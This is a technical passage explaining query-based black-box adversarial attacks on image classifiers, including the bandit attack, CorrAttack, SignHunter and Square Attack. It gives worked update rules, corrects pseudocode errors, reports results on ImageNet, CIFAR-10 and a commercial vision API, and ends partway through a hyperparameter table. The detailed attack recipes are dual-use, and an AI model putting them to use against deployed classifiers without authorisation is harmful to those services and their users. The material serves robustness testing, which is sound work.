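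Bandit optimisation takes its name from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that reveals only the payout of the lever just pulled. In each round, a player chooses an action and learns only that action's loss. The loss function may change between rounds. Theorists judge the player by regret, the total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. A good player keeps a running record of earlier rounds because they carry information about later ones.

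In the attack, the action is a gradient estimate v and the record is the latent vector, so the two coincide. The loss of an action is the negative of the slope along it,

$$\ell(v) = -\,\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

which is lowest when v points along the gradient. The attacker cannot differentiate ℓ, but can nudge v both ways, compare the two losses and shift v towards the better side.

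Classical regret bounds assume convex losses, but dividing by the length of v makes the loss non-convex. The image also changes during the attack. Ilyas and colleagues take their update rules from the theory behind these bounds but don't prove a regret bound for the attack, so the support for the method is experimental.

### One round of the attack

The attack has four adjustable lengths and rates besides the perturbation radius. Their symbols often cause mistakes because the published hyperparameter tables use η for both the learning rate and the finite-difference probe. The last column gives the argument names in *bandits.py*, Royal Bank of Canada's reimplementation of the attack in the AdverTorch library.

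| Quantity | Symbol | Printed pseudocode | Argument in AdverTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration length: how far to nudge the latent vector | r | δ | `exploration` |
| Finite-difference probe: how far to move the image when querying | δ | ϵ | `fd_eta` |
| Learning rate of the latent vector | η | η | `online_lr` |
| Step size of the image | h | h | `eps_iter` |
| Perturbation radius | ε | absent | `eps` |

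Starting from the original image and v = 0, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u with independent normal entries of variance 1/d, so that its length is about 1.
2. Nudge the latent vector both ways, to $q_+ = v + ru$ and $q_- = v - ru$.
3. Query the loss at $x+\delta q_+$ and at $x+\delta q_-$.
4. Compute the correction
$$\Delta = \frac{L(x+\delta q_+,y)-L(x+\delta q_-,y)}{\delta r}\,u$$
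and, for an l2 attack, update $v \leftarrow v+\eta\Delta$.
5. Move the image by h along $v/\|v\|$ for l2, or along sign(v) for l-infinity.
6. Project the image back into the ε-ball around the original and clip it to the valid pixel range.

With tiling, u and v have one entry per tile, and the attacker enlarges $q_+$ and $q_-$ to full size before querying. Copying each entry to s² pixels multiplies a vector's Euclidean norm by s, so without rescaling, the probe moves the image s times as far.

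For a small probe the loss is nearly linear, so the latent vector cancels out and the correction is close to $2(g\cdot u)\,u$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The additive update therefore sums the same terms that NES averages, except that NES clears the sum after every step.

A two-coordinate example shows the arithmetic. Let the loss have constant gradient (3, 4), with η, r and δ all equal to 0.1.

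- **First direction (1, 0).** The probes are (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). They change the loss by +0.03 and −0.03. Dividing the difference, 0.06, by δr = 0.01 gives Δ = (6, 0), and the latent vector becomes (0.6, 0).
- **Second direction (0, 1).** The probes are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.1). They change the loss by 0.22 and 0.14. The shared 0.18 comes from the latent vector and cancels. The difference, 0.08, gives Δ = (0, 8), and the latent vector becomes (0.6, 0.8).

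That vector is the gradient scaled to length 1. An image step of size h raises the loss by 3h after the first round and by 5h after the second, which is the largest increase possible for a step of that size. Two directions are enough only because the example has two coordinates.

### Errors to avoid when coding the l2 version

The pseudocode by Ilyas and colleagues, identical in the preprint and the ICLR version, appears to reverse the sign of the update. It computes Δ by subtracting the two losses in the opposite order from step 4, so Δ estimates the gradient of ℓ. To lower ℓ, the player should subtract this estimate, but the pseudocode adds it. If the pseudocode is followed literally, the example ends at (−0.6, −0.8), and the attack makes the classifier more confident in the correct class. Such an attack could not have produced the published success rates, so the error is probably only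 in the text. Royal Bank of Canada's code subtracts the losses in the order given in step 4.

The pseudocode also never projects the image onto the ε-ball. Its comment mentions a "boundary projection", but this refers to scaling the latent vector $v$ to length 1, so the image can still drift outside the ball. A success found there doesn't count. A third problem is that the pseudocode moves the image before the first update to $v$, when $v$ is zero and $v/\|v\|$ is undefined. Updating $v$ first solves this.

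Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry (2018) released their code in *blackbox bandits*, with a configuration file for each norm. A tester should check these points against that code before relying on a reimplementation. The `--tiling` option turns on the data prior. Without it, the code uses only the time prior.

Even correct implementations can differ. The definition of ℓ divides the latent vector by its length, but the pseudocode queries with undivided vectors. Royal Bank of Canada's version scales both probes to length 1 before querying, so it measures how the loss changes as the latent vector rotates. The same nudge rotates a longer vector less. This version also multiplies the measured slope by ru instead of u. In the example, these two differences cancel in the first round, which again gives (0.6, 0), but the second round gives (0.6, 0.13) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Learning rates therefore don't transfer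 between the two forms. With r = 0.01, the extra factor alone makes updates a hundred times smaller at the same learning rate.

The AdverTorch version has no tiling, runs 40 rounds by default, and continues after the classifier's first mistake, so it needs changes before a tester can use it to measure how many queries the attack needs. It treats the target's outputs as logits when computing cross-entropy. If the target returns probabilities, passing in their logarithms gives the same cross-entropy as logits would.

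### The l-infinity update

For l-infinity attacks, each entry of v stays between −1 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues update it by exponentiated gradients, a rule that multiplies weights instead of adding to them. For each entry, set p = (1 + v)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and compute

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\eta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\eta\Delta}+(1-p)\,e^{-\eta\Delta}}, \qquad v' = 2p'-1 .$$

One can read p as the current degree of belief that the slope is positive. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ removes the denominator:

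$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{2\eta\Delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Half the logarithm of p/(1 − p) is $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+v}{1-v}$, which is artanh(v), the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. Taking half the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\operatorname{artanh}(v') = \operatorname{artanh}(v)+\eta\Delta .$$

The rule applies the additive update to artanh(v). If v starts at zero, it equals the hyperbolic tangent of η times the sum of the corrections so far. With the corrections from the example, (6, 0) and (0, 8), a learning rate of 0.1 gives (0.54, 0.66), and a learning rate of 1 gives a vector with both entries above 0.9999.

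Large steps therefore push entries towards ±1. An entry near +1 can still turn negative, but only after opposing updates have cancelled the whole accumulated sum. In single-precision arithmetic it may never do so, because once artanh(v) passes about 9, p rounds to exactly 1, the term containing 1 − p becomes zero, and the formula returns +1 regardless of later updates. Storing artanh(v) and taking its hyperbolic tangent when needed avoids this problem.

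Squashing with the hyperbolic tangent does not directly affect the image step, which uses only sign(v), because the function preserves signs. The additive and exponentiated rules would produce identical images if the loss were linear and the probes unscaled. On a real network the images differ because v also determines where the attacker queries, and the exponentiated rule keeps every entry of v within bounds.

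The size of a step depends on Δ as well as on η. Without tiling, a typical entry of Δ is about $2\|g\|/d$, so a learning rate that looks very large may change each entry only slightly.

### How much a carried-over estimate helps in theory

Cheng and colleagues analyse a close relative of the bandit attack. Their method, prior-guided random gradient-free search (PRGF), measures the slope along a prior direction and along q random directions perpendicular to it, then projects the gradient onto the space they span, which gives the best estimate those measurements allow. If D is the squared cosine between the prior and the gradient, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is

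$$D+\frac{q}{d-1}(1-D).$$

This is never below q/d, the value without a prior. Measuring the prior takes one extra query, which is worth making when the prior's cosine exceeds that of a single random direction, about 0.002 on the large image.

PRGF weights the prior by its measured slope and reverses it if the slope is negative. The bandit attack cannot guarantee this correction because it uses its two queries to compare two nudges and never measures the slope along the latent vector. A stale latent vector therefore keeps moving the image the wrong way until enough new corrections outweigh it.

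The same formula shows how much the time prior could add. Suppose successive gradients have a cosine similarity of ρ and turn in directions unrelated to the estimate. Each step then keeps a fraction ρ² of the estimate's squared cosine and adds about q/d, which levels off at

$$\frac{q}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} .$$

At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3 times the squared cosine of a fresh estimate, so remembering earlier estimates helps as much as making 5.3 times as many queries at every step.

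That isn't enough to justify measuring only one direction per round. On the large image, one direction per round with ρ = 0.9 levels off at a cosine of 0.0044, below the 0.014 that NES gets from 50 fresh pairs. The single direction does better only if ρ exceeds about 0.99 from one round to the next. Small image steps help keep ρ that high. It also helps if part of the gradient persists throughout the attack, as the correlation that Ilyas and colleagues found over steps as long as 4.0 suggests.

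Cheng and colleagues find the same trade-off between step size and memory. Let a be the step size as a fraction of the best safe one. When the prior is the previous estimate, they prove that it keeps at least $(1-a)^2$ of its squared cosine after the step. At a full step, a = 1, this bound is zero, because the step may use up all the progress available along the old direction. A smaller step makes less progress but leaves a better prior, and the two effects roughly cancel. For any a between q/(d − 1) and 1, the method converges at the same rate as unguided search with the ideal step size, up to a constant factor.

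They tested this with targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images, using 20 random directions per step. Halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the median number of queries for unguided search from 777 to 1,596. With the previous estimate as a prior, the median rose only from 484 to 572, and halving the step size again raised it to 704. For a tester who cannot tune the step size on the target, this lower sensitivity may matter more than the reduction in queries at the best setting.

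The proofs assume a smooth, convex function and exact slopes. A classifier's loss is not convex, so the proofs give a reason to expect a carried-over estimate to help but do not guarantee it. The MNIST result also benefits from the small image size, since 20 directions are a much larger share of 784 dimensions than of 268,203.

### Results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues compared NES, the time prior alone, and both priors together on 10,000 ImageNet images. They allowed at most 10,000 queries per image, set the radius to 0.05 for l-infinity and 5 for l2, and tuned each method by grid search. In the last column, which is calculated from their figures, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

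| Norm | Method | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries on images NES fooled | Mean queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| l-infinity | Time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,730 |
| l-infinity | Time prior and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,530 |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 | 5,370 |
| l2 | Time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 | 4,910 |
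| l2 | Time prior and tiling | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 | 3,120 |

Averages over successful attacks alone can mislead. Under l-infinity, the time prior averaged slightly more queries than NES (1,781 against 1,735) only because it also fooled harder images. On the images that NES fooled, the time prior needed 30% fewer queries. Even this comparison favors NES, since it leaves out every image on which NES ran out of budget.

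The time prior nearly halved the failure rate under l-infinity but cut it by only four percentage points under l2. A likely reason is that the image already accumulates the steps NES takes, even though NES discards each gradient estimate. A latent vector therefore adds little until projection starts to undo changes to the image. Under l-infinity this happens early, because five steps of the size used for NES can bring a coordinate to its limit, but the projection does not clip the latent vector.

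Adding tiling to the time prior cut the failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6% under l-infinity and from 30.4% to 15.5% under l2. No run used tiling alone, so the results don't show how much of the combined gain it would produce without the time prior.

Several of the paper's headline claims overstate the results in the table. The text says the full attack fails six times less often than NES under l-infinity and three times less often under l2, but the table gives ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. It also claims 2.5 and 5 times the query efficiency on images that NES fooled, where the table gives 2.5 and 2.9. The abstract's "two to four times fewer queries" is closer. The first version of the paper, from July 2018, claimed gains of two to three times on both measures. The table is the better source to cite, but it covers only the network on which the hyperparameters were tuned. With the same settings, the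 attack failed more often than NES on VGG16 under l2.

### CorrAttack: choosing blocks instead of directions

CorrAttack also treats the attack as a bandit problem, but each action changes a single square block in one colour channel. It uses a contextual bandit, in which the player sees a description of each option, or arm, before choosing. Each arm is one such block, described by four numbers: its row, column, channel, and a summary of its pixels from principal component analysis. The reward is the decrease in a margin-based attack loss.

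The attack first tries changing a random 3% of the blocks. It then uses a Gaussian process to estimate the effect of changing every other block from the effects measured so far. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts values at untried points and gives an uncertainty for each. The attack picks the block with the largest expected improvement, queries the change, and keeps it if the loss falls. This method also uses both of the bandit attack's priors. The model's description of each block includes its location because neighbouring blocks behave alike, and the model keeps old measurements because most of them remain valid after a change. The attack deletes the oldest measurements and those near a block it has just changed.

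CorrAttack also chooses tile size differently. It starts with blocks 32 pixels wide, which gives only 147 arms on a 224 by 224 colour image, and halves the width whenever the best expected improvement becomes too small. Most attacks succeed before they reach the fine blocks.

The attack has two versions. "Diff" tries a small step up and a small step down on each block, while "Flip" sets every block to +ε or −ε at random and then flips blocks one at a time. Huang and colleagues tested both against ResNet-50, using the correctly classified images from a set of 1,000 ImageNet images. They limited the attacks to an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The comparison included PARSI, an earlier attack that flips blocks by greedy search without a predictive model, and NAttack, which learns a distribution of adversarial changes.

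| Attack | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: mean queries | Targeted: success | Targeted: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.2% | 1,178 | 52.7% | 5,762 |
| Bandit attack | 96.9% | 433 | 40.2% | 5,672 |
| NAttack | 99.7% | 401 | 89.1% | 3,799 |
| PARSI | 99.7% | 432 | 64.9% | 3,403 |
| CorrAttack, Diff | 99.9% | 419 | 81.8% | 4,064 |
| CorrAttack, Flip | 100% | 150 | 96.4% | 2,531 |

PARSI and the Flip version search almost the same set of changes, but PARSI needs 432 queries and the Flip version needs 150. This is good evidence that predicting which block to try next helps. Flipping also accounts for much of the advantage, since the Diff version uses the same kind of prediction but needs about as many queries as PARSI.

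The bandit attack compares much less favorably with NES here than in its own paper. On untargeted attacks it used about a third as many queries as NES but failed more often, and on targeted attacks it succeeded less often with almost the same number of queries. Huang and colleagues tuned NES for this experiment but kept the bandit attack's published settings, which came from untargeted attacks on Inception v3. That makes the comparison unfair to the bandit attack, but it still shows that a well-tuned NES is a stronger baseline than its 22.2% failure rate on Inception v3 suggests.

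The order changed again on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, where the Flip version fooled the network on 79.2% of images, the bandit attack on 55.8% and NES on 24.1%. Huang and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service with a limit of 500 queries. The Flip version removed the top label from eight of ten images, while PARSI and NAttack each did so for seven.

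## The sign-search attack step by step

CorrAttack's Flip version moves between vertices of the l-infinity ball by reversing the sign of one block at a time, and it uses a statistical model to choose the next block. SignHunter, published a year earlier, instead reverses ever smaller blocks in a fixed order and keeps every flip that does not lower the loss. It has nothing to tune, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say, but on large images its progress depends on the order in which the tester lists the coordinates. That order acts as a spatial prior, although they present the attack as needing no prior about images.

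### Why each sign is a separate choice

Assume for now that the loss is linear inside the ball, with gradient g. The rise in loss along a sign vector s is then proportional to the score

$$\sum_i s_i g_i .$$

As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker can choose each sign separately, a property that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call separability. This reduces a search over $2^d$ sign vectors to d choices between plus and minus. Flipping coordinate i changes the score by $-2s_ig_i$, so the attacker can find the sign of $g_i$ by comparing the loss before and after the flip.

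Flipping a whole block B changes the score by

$$-2\sum_{i\in B}s_ig_i .$$

One comparison therefore shows whether the block's signs are mostly right or mostly wrong, with more weight on coordinates that have larger gradients. If most are wrong, flipping the block can correct thousands of signs with a single query, though it also makes the few correct ones wrong.

A real loss is not linear, so its maximum may not be at a vertex. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran white-box PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 8 grey levels. Most coordinates of the perturbation ended at +8 or −8, and results on ImageNet were similar. A second test is stronger evidence, because PGD's sign steps push coordinates outwards anyway. On 100 images, a greedy search over vertices reached about the same loss as PGD,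 and a more thorough local search reached a slightly higher one. An attacker under l-infinity therefore seems to lose little by searching only the vertices.

### SignHunter on four coordinates

The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting sign vector s and query the loss at $x+\varepsilon s$.
2. Flip all the signs and query again. Keep the flip if the loss has not fallen, and undo it otherwise.
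3. Do the same for the first half of the coordinates, the second half, each quarter in turn, and so on down to single coordinates.
4. Stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

Take the gradient (3, −1, 2, −2) and start from (+, +, +, +).

| Evaluation | Signs flipped | Vector tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (+, +, +, +) | 2 | starting point |
| 2 | all | (−, −, −, −) | −2 | undo |
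| 3 | first half | (−, −, +, +) | −2 | undo |
| 4 | second half | (+, +, −, −) | 2 | keep (tie) |
| 5 | coordinate 1 | (−, +, −, −) | −4 | undo |
| 6 | coordinate 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 4 | keep |
| 7 | coordinate 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 8 | keep |
| 8 | coordinate 4 | (+, −, +, +) | 4 | undo |

The search ends at (+, −, +, −), the sign vector of the gradient, which has the highest possible score. Evaluation 4 produced a tie because the slopes in the second half, 2 and −2, cancel. Keeping that flip corrected the fourth sign but made the third wrong, and evaluation 7 corrected the third.

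The printed pseudocode differs from this description only in that it sets the best score so far to minus infinity and never evaluates the starting vector, so it always keeps the first flip. In the example, it would begin at (−, −, −, −) and reach the same answer in seven evaluations, with scores −2, 2, 2, −4, 4, 0 and 8. If the starting vector is all ones, which would brighten the whole image by ε, the pseudocode instead begins by darkening the image by ε, even if brightening does more damage. Evaluating the starting vector first takes one more query and lets the attack choose between the two.

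### From sign vector to adversarial image

SignHunter sets the finite-difference probe δ equal to the perturbation radius ε, so every query is also a candidate adversarial image. (Under l2, projection shrinks the change to ε/√d per coordinate.) The published score subtracts the loss at the unaltered image and divides by δ. Neither operation affects which of two vectors scores higher, so an implementation can compare losses directly.

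It should also check the predicted class in every answer. The pseudocode checks only the image it keeps, but a probe with a lower cross-entropy than the kept image can occasionally be misclassified when the kept image is not. Each decision depends on the previous one, so the queries for a single image have to run in sequence. But every image follows the same schedule of blocks, which makes it easy to attack many images in one batch.

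The pseudocode has a problem when the search gets through all the single coordinates with budget left. The search then restarts from the altered image with a new sign vector and steps of ε. A coordinate already at +ε either stays there because of clipping or returns to its original value, so it cannot reach −ε. If the new vector is random, about half of the coordinates return to their original values at once.

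Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the loss dip after roughly every 2d queries in their MNIST challenge run, and conjectured that the images were no longer at vertices. They suggested steps of 2ε but left the change for future work. With a step of 2ε, clipping always puts the coordinate at +ε or −ε. A tester can get the same effect by keeping the old sign vector and continuing to flip parts of it around the original image. The problem does not arise on a 299 by 299 colour image with a limit of 10,000 queries, because the queries run out long before the first pass ends.

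### What the guarantee covers

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete pass makes SignHunter at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method. By the end of the pass, the search has flipped every coordinate alone and compared the losses before and after the flip. Separability ensures that each comparison gives the correct sign and that later flips of other coordinates can't make it wrong.

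When d is a power of two, the pass makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + d = 2d − 1 flips, or 2d evaluations including the initial one. For other d, the theorem's formula, $2^{\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+1}$, lies between 2d and 4d. For d = 268,203 it gives 1,048,576, almost twice the 536,406 that the paper quotes as 2d. Much of the excess is wasted because the pseudocode rounds block lengths up, runs past the end of the vector, and then "flips" empty blocks, each of which repeats an earlier query. Skipping the empty blocks reduces the pass to about 607,000 flips on the 268,203-dimensional image, and from 2,047 to 1,608 on MNIST.

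The guarantee is a weak reason to prefer this search. As Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out, flipping coordinates one by one recovers every sign in d + 1 queries. Finite differences along each axis take the same number of queries and also recover the magnitudes. A method that uses only comparisons needs at least d + 1 queries, because each comparison gives one bit and there are d signs to determine.

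Starting with large blocks allows early progress. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give the example of a gradient whose entries all have the same magnitude and a starting vector that is right throughout the first half and wrong throughout the second. SignHunter then needs three queries, compared with d + 1 for flipping one sign at a time. The example works because the errors line up with a block, which would almost never happen with a random starting vector. On real images, something has to make the errors line up this way.

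The theorem also assumes that finite differences rank sign vectors in the same order as the true slopes. This is demanding when the probe is the entire perturbation radius, but it allows some curvature. Moon and colleagues give a two-coordinate loss, $\log(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$, which is 0.13 at (−1, −1), 0.69 at (1, −1) and 2.13 at (1, 1). Raising the first coordinate adds 0.57, and then raising the second adds 1.43. The other coordinate affects the size of each gain but not its direction, so a sign search still finds the best vertex.

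In a deep network, the best sign for one pixel can depend on the signs of others. SignHunter may therefore end at a better or worse vertex than the gradient's sign vector. It often benefits from measuring the loss at the full radius, because FGSM relies on the slope at the original image, which can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 under l2, SignHunter failed on 21% of images, compared with 32% for single-step FGSM.

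### The Hamming-distance bound

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly motivate the search for signs with a result about guessing hidden codes. The Hamming distance between two sign vectors is the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose an oracle reports the Hamming distance between each submitted vector and the gradient's sign vector. Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, bounds the number of queries needed by counting. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to d, so m queries have at most $(d+1)^m$ possible sequences of answers. Different hidden vectors must produce different sequences, and there are $2^d$ hidden vectors. Therefore

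$$m \ge \frac{d}{\log_2(d+1)} .$$

This gives at least 82 queries on MNIST, 266 on CIFAR-10, and about 14,900 on a 299 by 299 colour image. Even with a perfect Hamming oracle, 10,000 queries would not be enough to recover every gradient sign for the 299 by 299 image.

The preprint's introduction describes this number of queries as guaranteed, but it is a lower bound, which does not imply that any method can attain it. Vaishampayan's explicit designs use 4 queries to identify 5 signs and 70 queries to identify 151 signs, for which the bound is 21. He also cites a proof that, for very long vectors, some fixed set of queries comes within a factor of about 3.2 of the bound.

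SignHunter cannot approach this bound because it uses each loss only to decide whether a flip helped, whereas a Hamming oracle can give d + 1 different answers. The bound shows that the signs might be found with few queries if each answer carried more information, which led Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly to try a method that extracts more from each loss value.

### Two searches that did worse

That method treats the loss as a noisy Hamming oracle. If every slope had the same magnitude a, a sign vector with r wrong entries would have a score of a(d − 2r), and the tester could solve for r. With unequal slopes, the tester needs the average magnitude among the correct coordinates and among the wrong ones, but knows neither. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly estimated both averages by measuring a sample of single coordinates.

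The conversion from score to distance can fail, for example when the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2). The sign vectors (+, +, +, +) and (−, −, +, −) both score 2, but the first has two wrong signs and the second has one. Using the average magnitude of 2, the conversion gives a distance of 1.5 for both.

Maurer's search strategy for Hamming oracles could not handle such errors. In a test with 80 coordinates of equal magnitude, it found the hidden vector after about 21 queries. When the magnitudes took two values, it used 51 queries and still returned a vector with four wrong signs. Gradient magnitudes on real images were fairly concentrated, but this strategy needs them to be almost equal.

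The other alternative arranges all $2^d$ sign vectors along a line in Gray-code order, in which each vector differs from the next by one sign. It divides the line into a tree of intervals and explores the most promising ones. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove a bound on how far the best vector found can fall short of the optimum. The bound requires scores to vary smoothly along the line, which they support with plots for three and four coordinates. Because the list of vectors is finite, some constant always satisfies this condition, but it may be so large that the bound is uninformative in high dimensions. Vectors that differ in a single sign can also lie at opposite ends of the line.

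With seven coordinates, the Gray-code search and SignHunter both found the exact sign vector, and SignHunter took 14 queries. The Gray-code search was slow because it searches the entire line for the global optimum, although an attacker only needs a vector good enough to cause a mistake.

### What 10,000 queries settle on a large image

After the round with blocks of m coordinates, SignHunter has chosen one orientation for each block but has not changed the relative signs inside it. The table shows how far the search gets on a 299 by 299 colour image. The last column assumes the tester lists the image row by row, with the three colour values of each pixel side by side, so one row holds 897 coordinates.

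| Flips made | Block size just completed | What one block covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268,203 | the whole image |
| 15 | 33,526 | a band about 37 rows high |
| 511 | 1,048 | slightly more than one row |
| 1,023 | 524 | 175 neighbouring pixels |
| 4,095 | 131 | 44 neighbouring pixels |
| 8,191 | 66 | 22 neighbouring pixels |

About 1,800 queries then remain for the 8,128 blocks of 33 coordinates, enough to test 22% of them. A 10,000-query attack therefore never tests the sign of a block smaller than 33 coordinates, or 11 neighbouring pixels in one row. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that successful ImageNet attacks took 579 queries on average, and an attack of that length ends in the round with blocks of 524 coordinates.

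The quality of a sign vector made of such large blocks depends on how the signs within each block relate to the gradient. Suppose first that they are unrelated and that the slopes follow a bell curve. The slopes then largely cancel, and settling blocks of m coordinates achieves about 1/√m of the highest possible score, which is 4% for blocks of 524, 12% for blocks of 66, and 17% for blocks of 33. A search through B such blocks takes about 2B queries and reaches √(B/d), the same as NES gets from B pairs of queries when the gradient is fixed, so halving blocks has no advantage over random directions unless there is a spatial pattern to exploit.

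The advantage must come from neighbouring slopes that share a sign, and the flattening order determines whether neighbours fall in the same block. If the image is listed by colour channel instead, a block of 33 values covers one colour channel of 33 pixels. Listing it column by column turns the early horizontal bands into vertical ones. A random order scatters each block over the whole image and removes the benefit. The published description does not specify an order, so two faithful implementations can need different numbers of queries on the same network.

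The starting vector also matters. The pseudocode draws it at random, though a comment gives all ones as an example. Starting from all ones gives every unsplit block a single sign, so neighbouring slopes that agree add up. If the start is random, each block keeps a random internal pattern that flips can only reverse, and the order no longer helps. A tester should start from all ones and report both the starting vector and the order.

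Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly credit shared signs for SignHunter's rapid progress on an artificial loss that they used to tune the competing attacks. They also list priors as an open question and note that the bandit attack searches a space about 36 times smaller. Within 10,000 queries, however, the two attacks work at almost the same resolution, since the bandit attack's tiles contain 36 coordinates. The attacks differ in the shape of their blocks, which are squares in the bandit attack and strips in SignHunter.

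The shape of the changed region can greatly affect how many queries an attack needs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also keeps nearly every coordinate at +ε or −ε, but resets randomly placed squares. The paper compared regions of different shapes with the same number of pixels, on a ResNet-50 with an l-infinity radius of 0.05. With one sign per colour channel, the attack took an average of 339 queries for scattered pixels, 93 for rectangles, and 73 for squares. With independent signs for every coordinate, squares took 153. These results suggest that compact blocks with uniform signs account for much of the efficiency of attacks of this kind, but they come from a different search and so do not measure SignHunter's dependence on order.

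### Tests on adversarially trained models

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested SignHunter on two adversarially trained networks from public challenges, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They attacked 10,000 test images on each network, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

| Accuracy left after the attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8 of 255 |
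|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| Best black-box entry until then | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| PGD with several restarts (white-box) | 89.71% | 45.71% |
| Best white-box entry | 88.56% | 44.71% |

SignHunter led the black-box rankings for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as of February 2019, but the comparison was uneven because the other black-box entries transferred images made on different networks and sent no queries to the target. The white-box results are a better comparison. SignHunter came within about three percentage points of the best white-box entry on each dataset, which is close for an attack that sees only scores. Its successful attacks took an average of 233 queries on MNIST and 569 on CIFAR-10.

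On ImageNet, the target was an Inception v3 defended against transferred attacks by ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made on several other networks. At a radius of 0.0625, the strongest transferred attack raised the error rate to 33.4%. SignHunter raised it to 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. The network misclassified 26.73% of the images before any attack, so SignHunter fooled it on about 19% of the correctly classified images within 20 queries and 87% within 1,000. If the attacker lists the pixels row by row, 20 queries are barely enough to choose signs for a few horizontal bands. Training against transferred examples evidently gave this network little protection against an attacker who can query it.

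Moon and colleagues obtained similar results with their own vertex search, which Huang and colleagues called PARSI. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on an adversarially trained network, with a radius of 8 and up to 20,000 queries. The vertex search succeeded on 48.0% of the images, compared with 47.2% for white-box PGD with 20 steps, 38.6% for the bandit attack and 29.5% for NES. Vertex search can therefore outperform gradient estimators without SignHunter's way of dividing the image.

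Other tests show that a failed SignHunter attack is poor evidence of robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network to 88.25%, compared with 91.47% for SignHunter. But they ran their attack 50 times per image with 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million queries per image, compared with 5,000 for SignHunter.

The gap was far wider on networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that penalise certain patterns in the logits. Both are known to hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks without removing them. On MNIST, SignHunter left accuracies of 62.1% and 65.7%, compared with 33.3% and 37.3% for the bandit attack and 6.1% and 2.6% for a single run of Square Attack. A tester using only SignHunter would have overestimated the first network's accuracy under attack tenfold. The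 faulty second pass may partly explain SignHunter's weak results on MNIST, where a pass ends after about 2,000 queries. SignHunter did much better on the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, leaving 0.1% and 13.2%, compared with 14.3% and 27.7% for the bandit attack.

### Later sign searches

Moon and colleagues published their search in the same year as SignHunter. It starts with square blocks 32 pixels wide in each colour channel and later splits each square into four, whereas SignHunter halves a flattened list. It measures how much flipping each block would raise the loss, then flips the blocks with the largest increases first. Because flipping one block can change the effect of flipping another, it measures the leading block again before accepting the flip. Ranking the blocks takes extra queries at the start of each round, so the attack limits them by handling 64 blocks at a time. Its only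 setting is the initial block size, and results changed little between 32, 64 and 128 pixels.

Square Attack replaces the fixed grid with randomly placed squares. It begins with random vertical stripes one pixel wide, then picks a random square at each step and sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps the change if the margin falls. Its steps of 2ε, followed by clipping, avoid the problem that SignHunter has on its second pass. On a 299 by 299 image, the default schedule shrinks the squares from 67 pixels wide to 4 over 10,000 queries, so the final squares contain 48 coordinates, not many more than SignHunter's smallest blocks. Later squares can cover any part of the image again, which makes a poor early choice easier to correct.

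Some label-only attacks also use sign searches. *Sign-OPT* estimates the signs of directional derivatives from labels. *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* presents the Sign Flip Attack, which starts from a misclassified image, repeatedly shrinks the perturbation, and flips the signs of a few random coordinates to find a better adversarial example. *RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of black-box attacks, credits the Sign Flip Attack with high success rates under l-infinity but notes that it depends on a good starting image and that random flips may be less efficient than a directed search.

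*GreedyPixel* (2025) continues the greedy approach at a finer grain than SignHunter. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, still describes SignHunter, alongside Square Attack and BruSLe, a 2024 attack that uses a Bayesian method to choose a few pixels to change.

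## Setting the hyperparameters and recognising a bad run

The bandit attack has five settings, and published values for the same dataset and norm differ by up to a factor of a million. The table lists the values that Ilyas and colleagues used and those that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly chose when they compared the bandit attack with SignHunter. Image steps and probes for CIFAR-10 are on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the others are on the 0–1 scale.

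| Values from | Test | Image step h | Learning rate η | Exploration r | Probe δ | Tile size as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, l-infinity | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 6 px |
| Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, l2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6 px |
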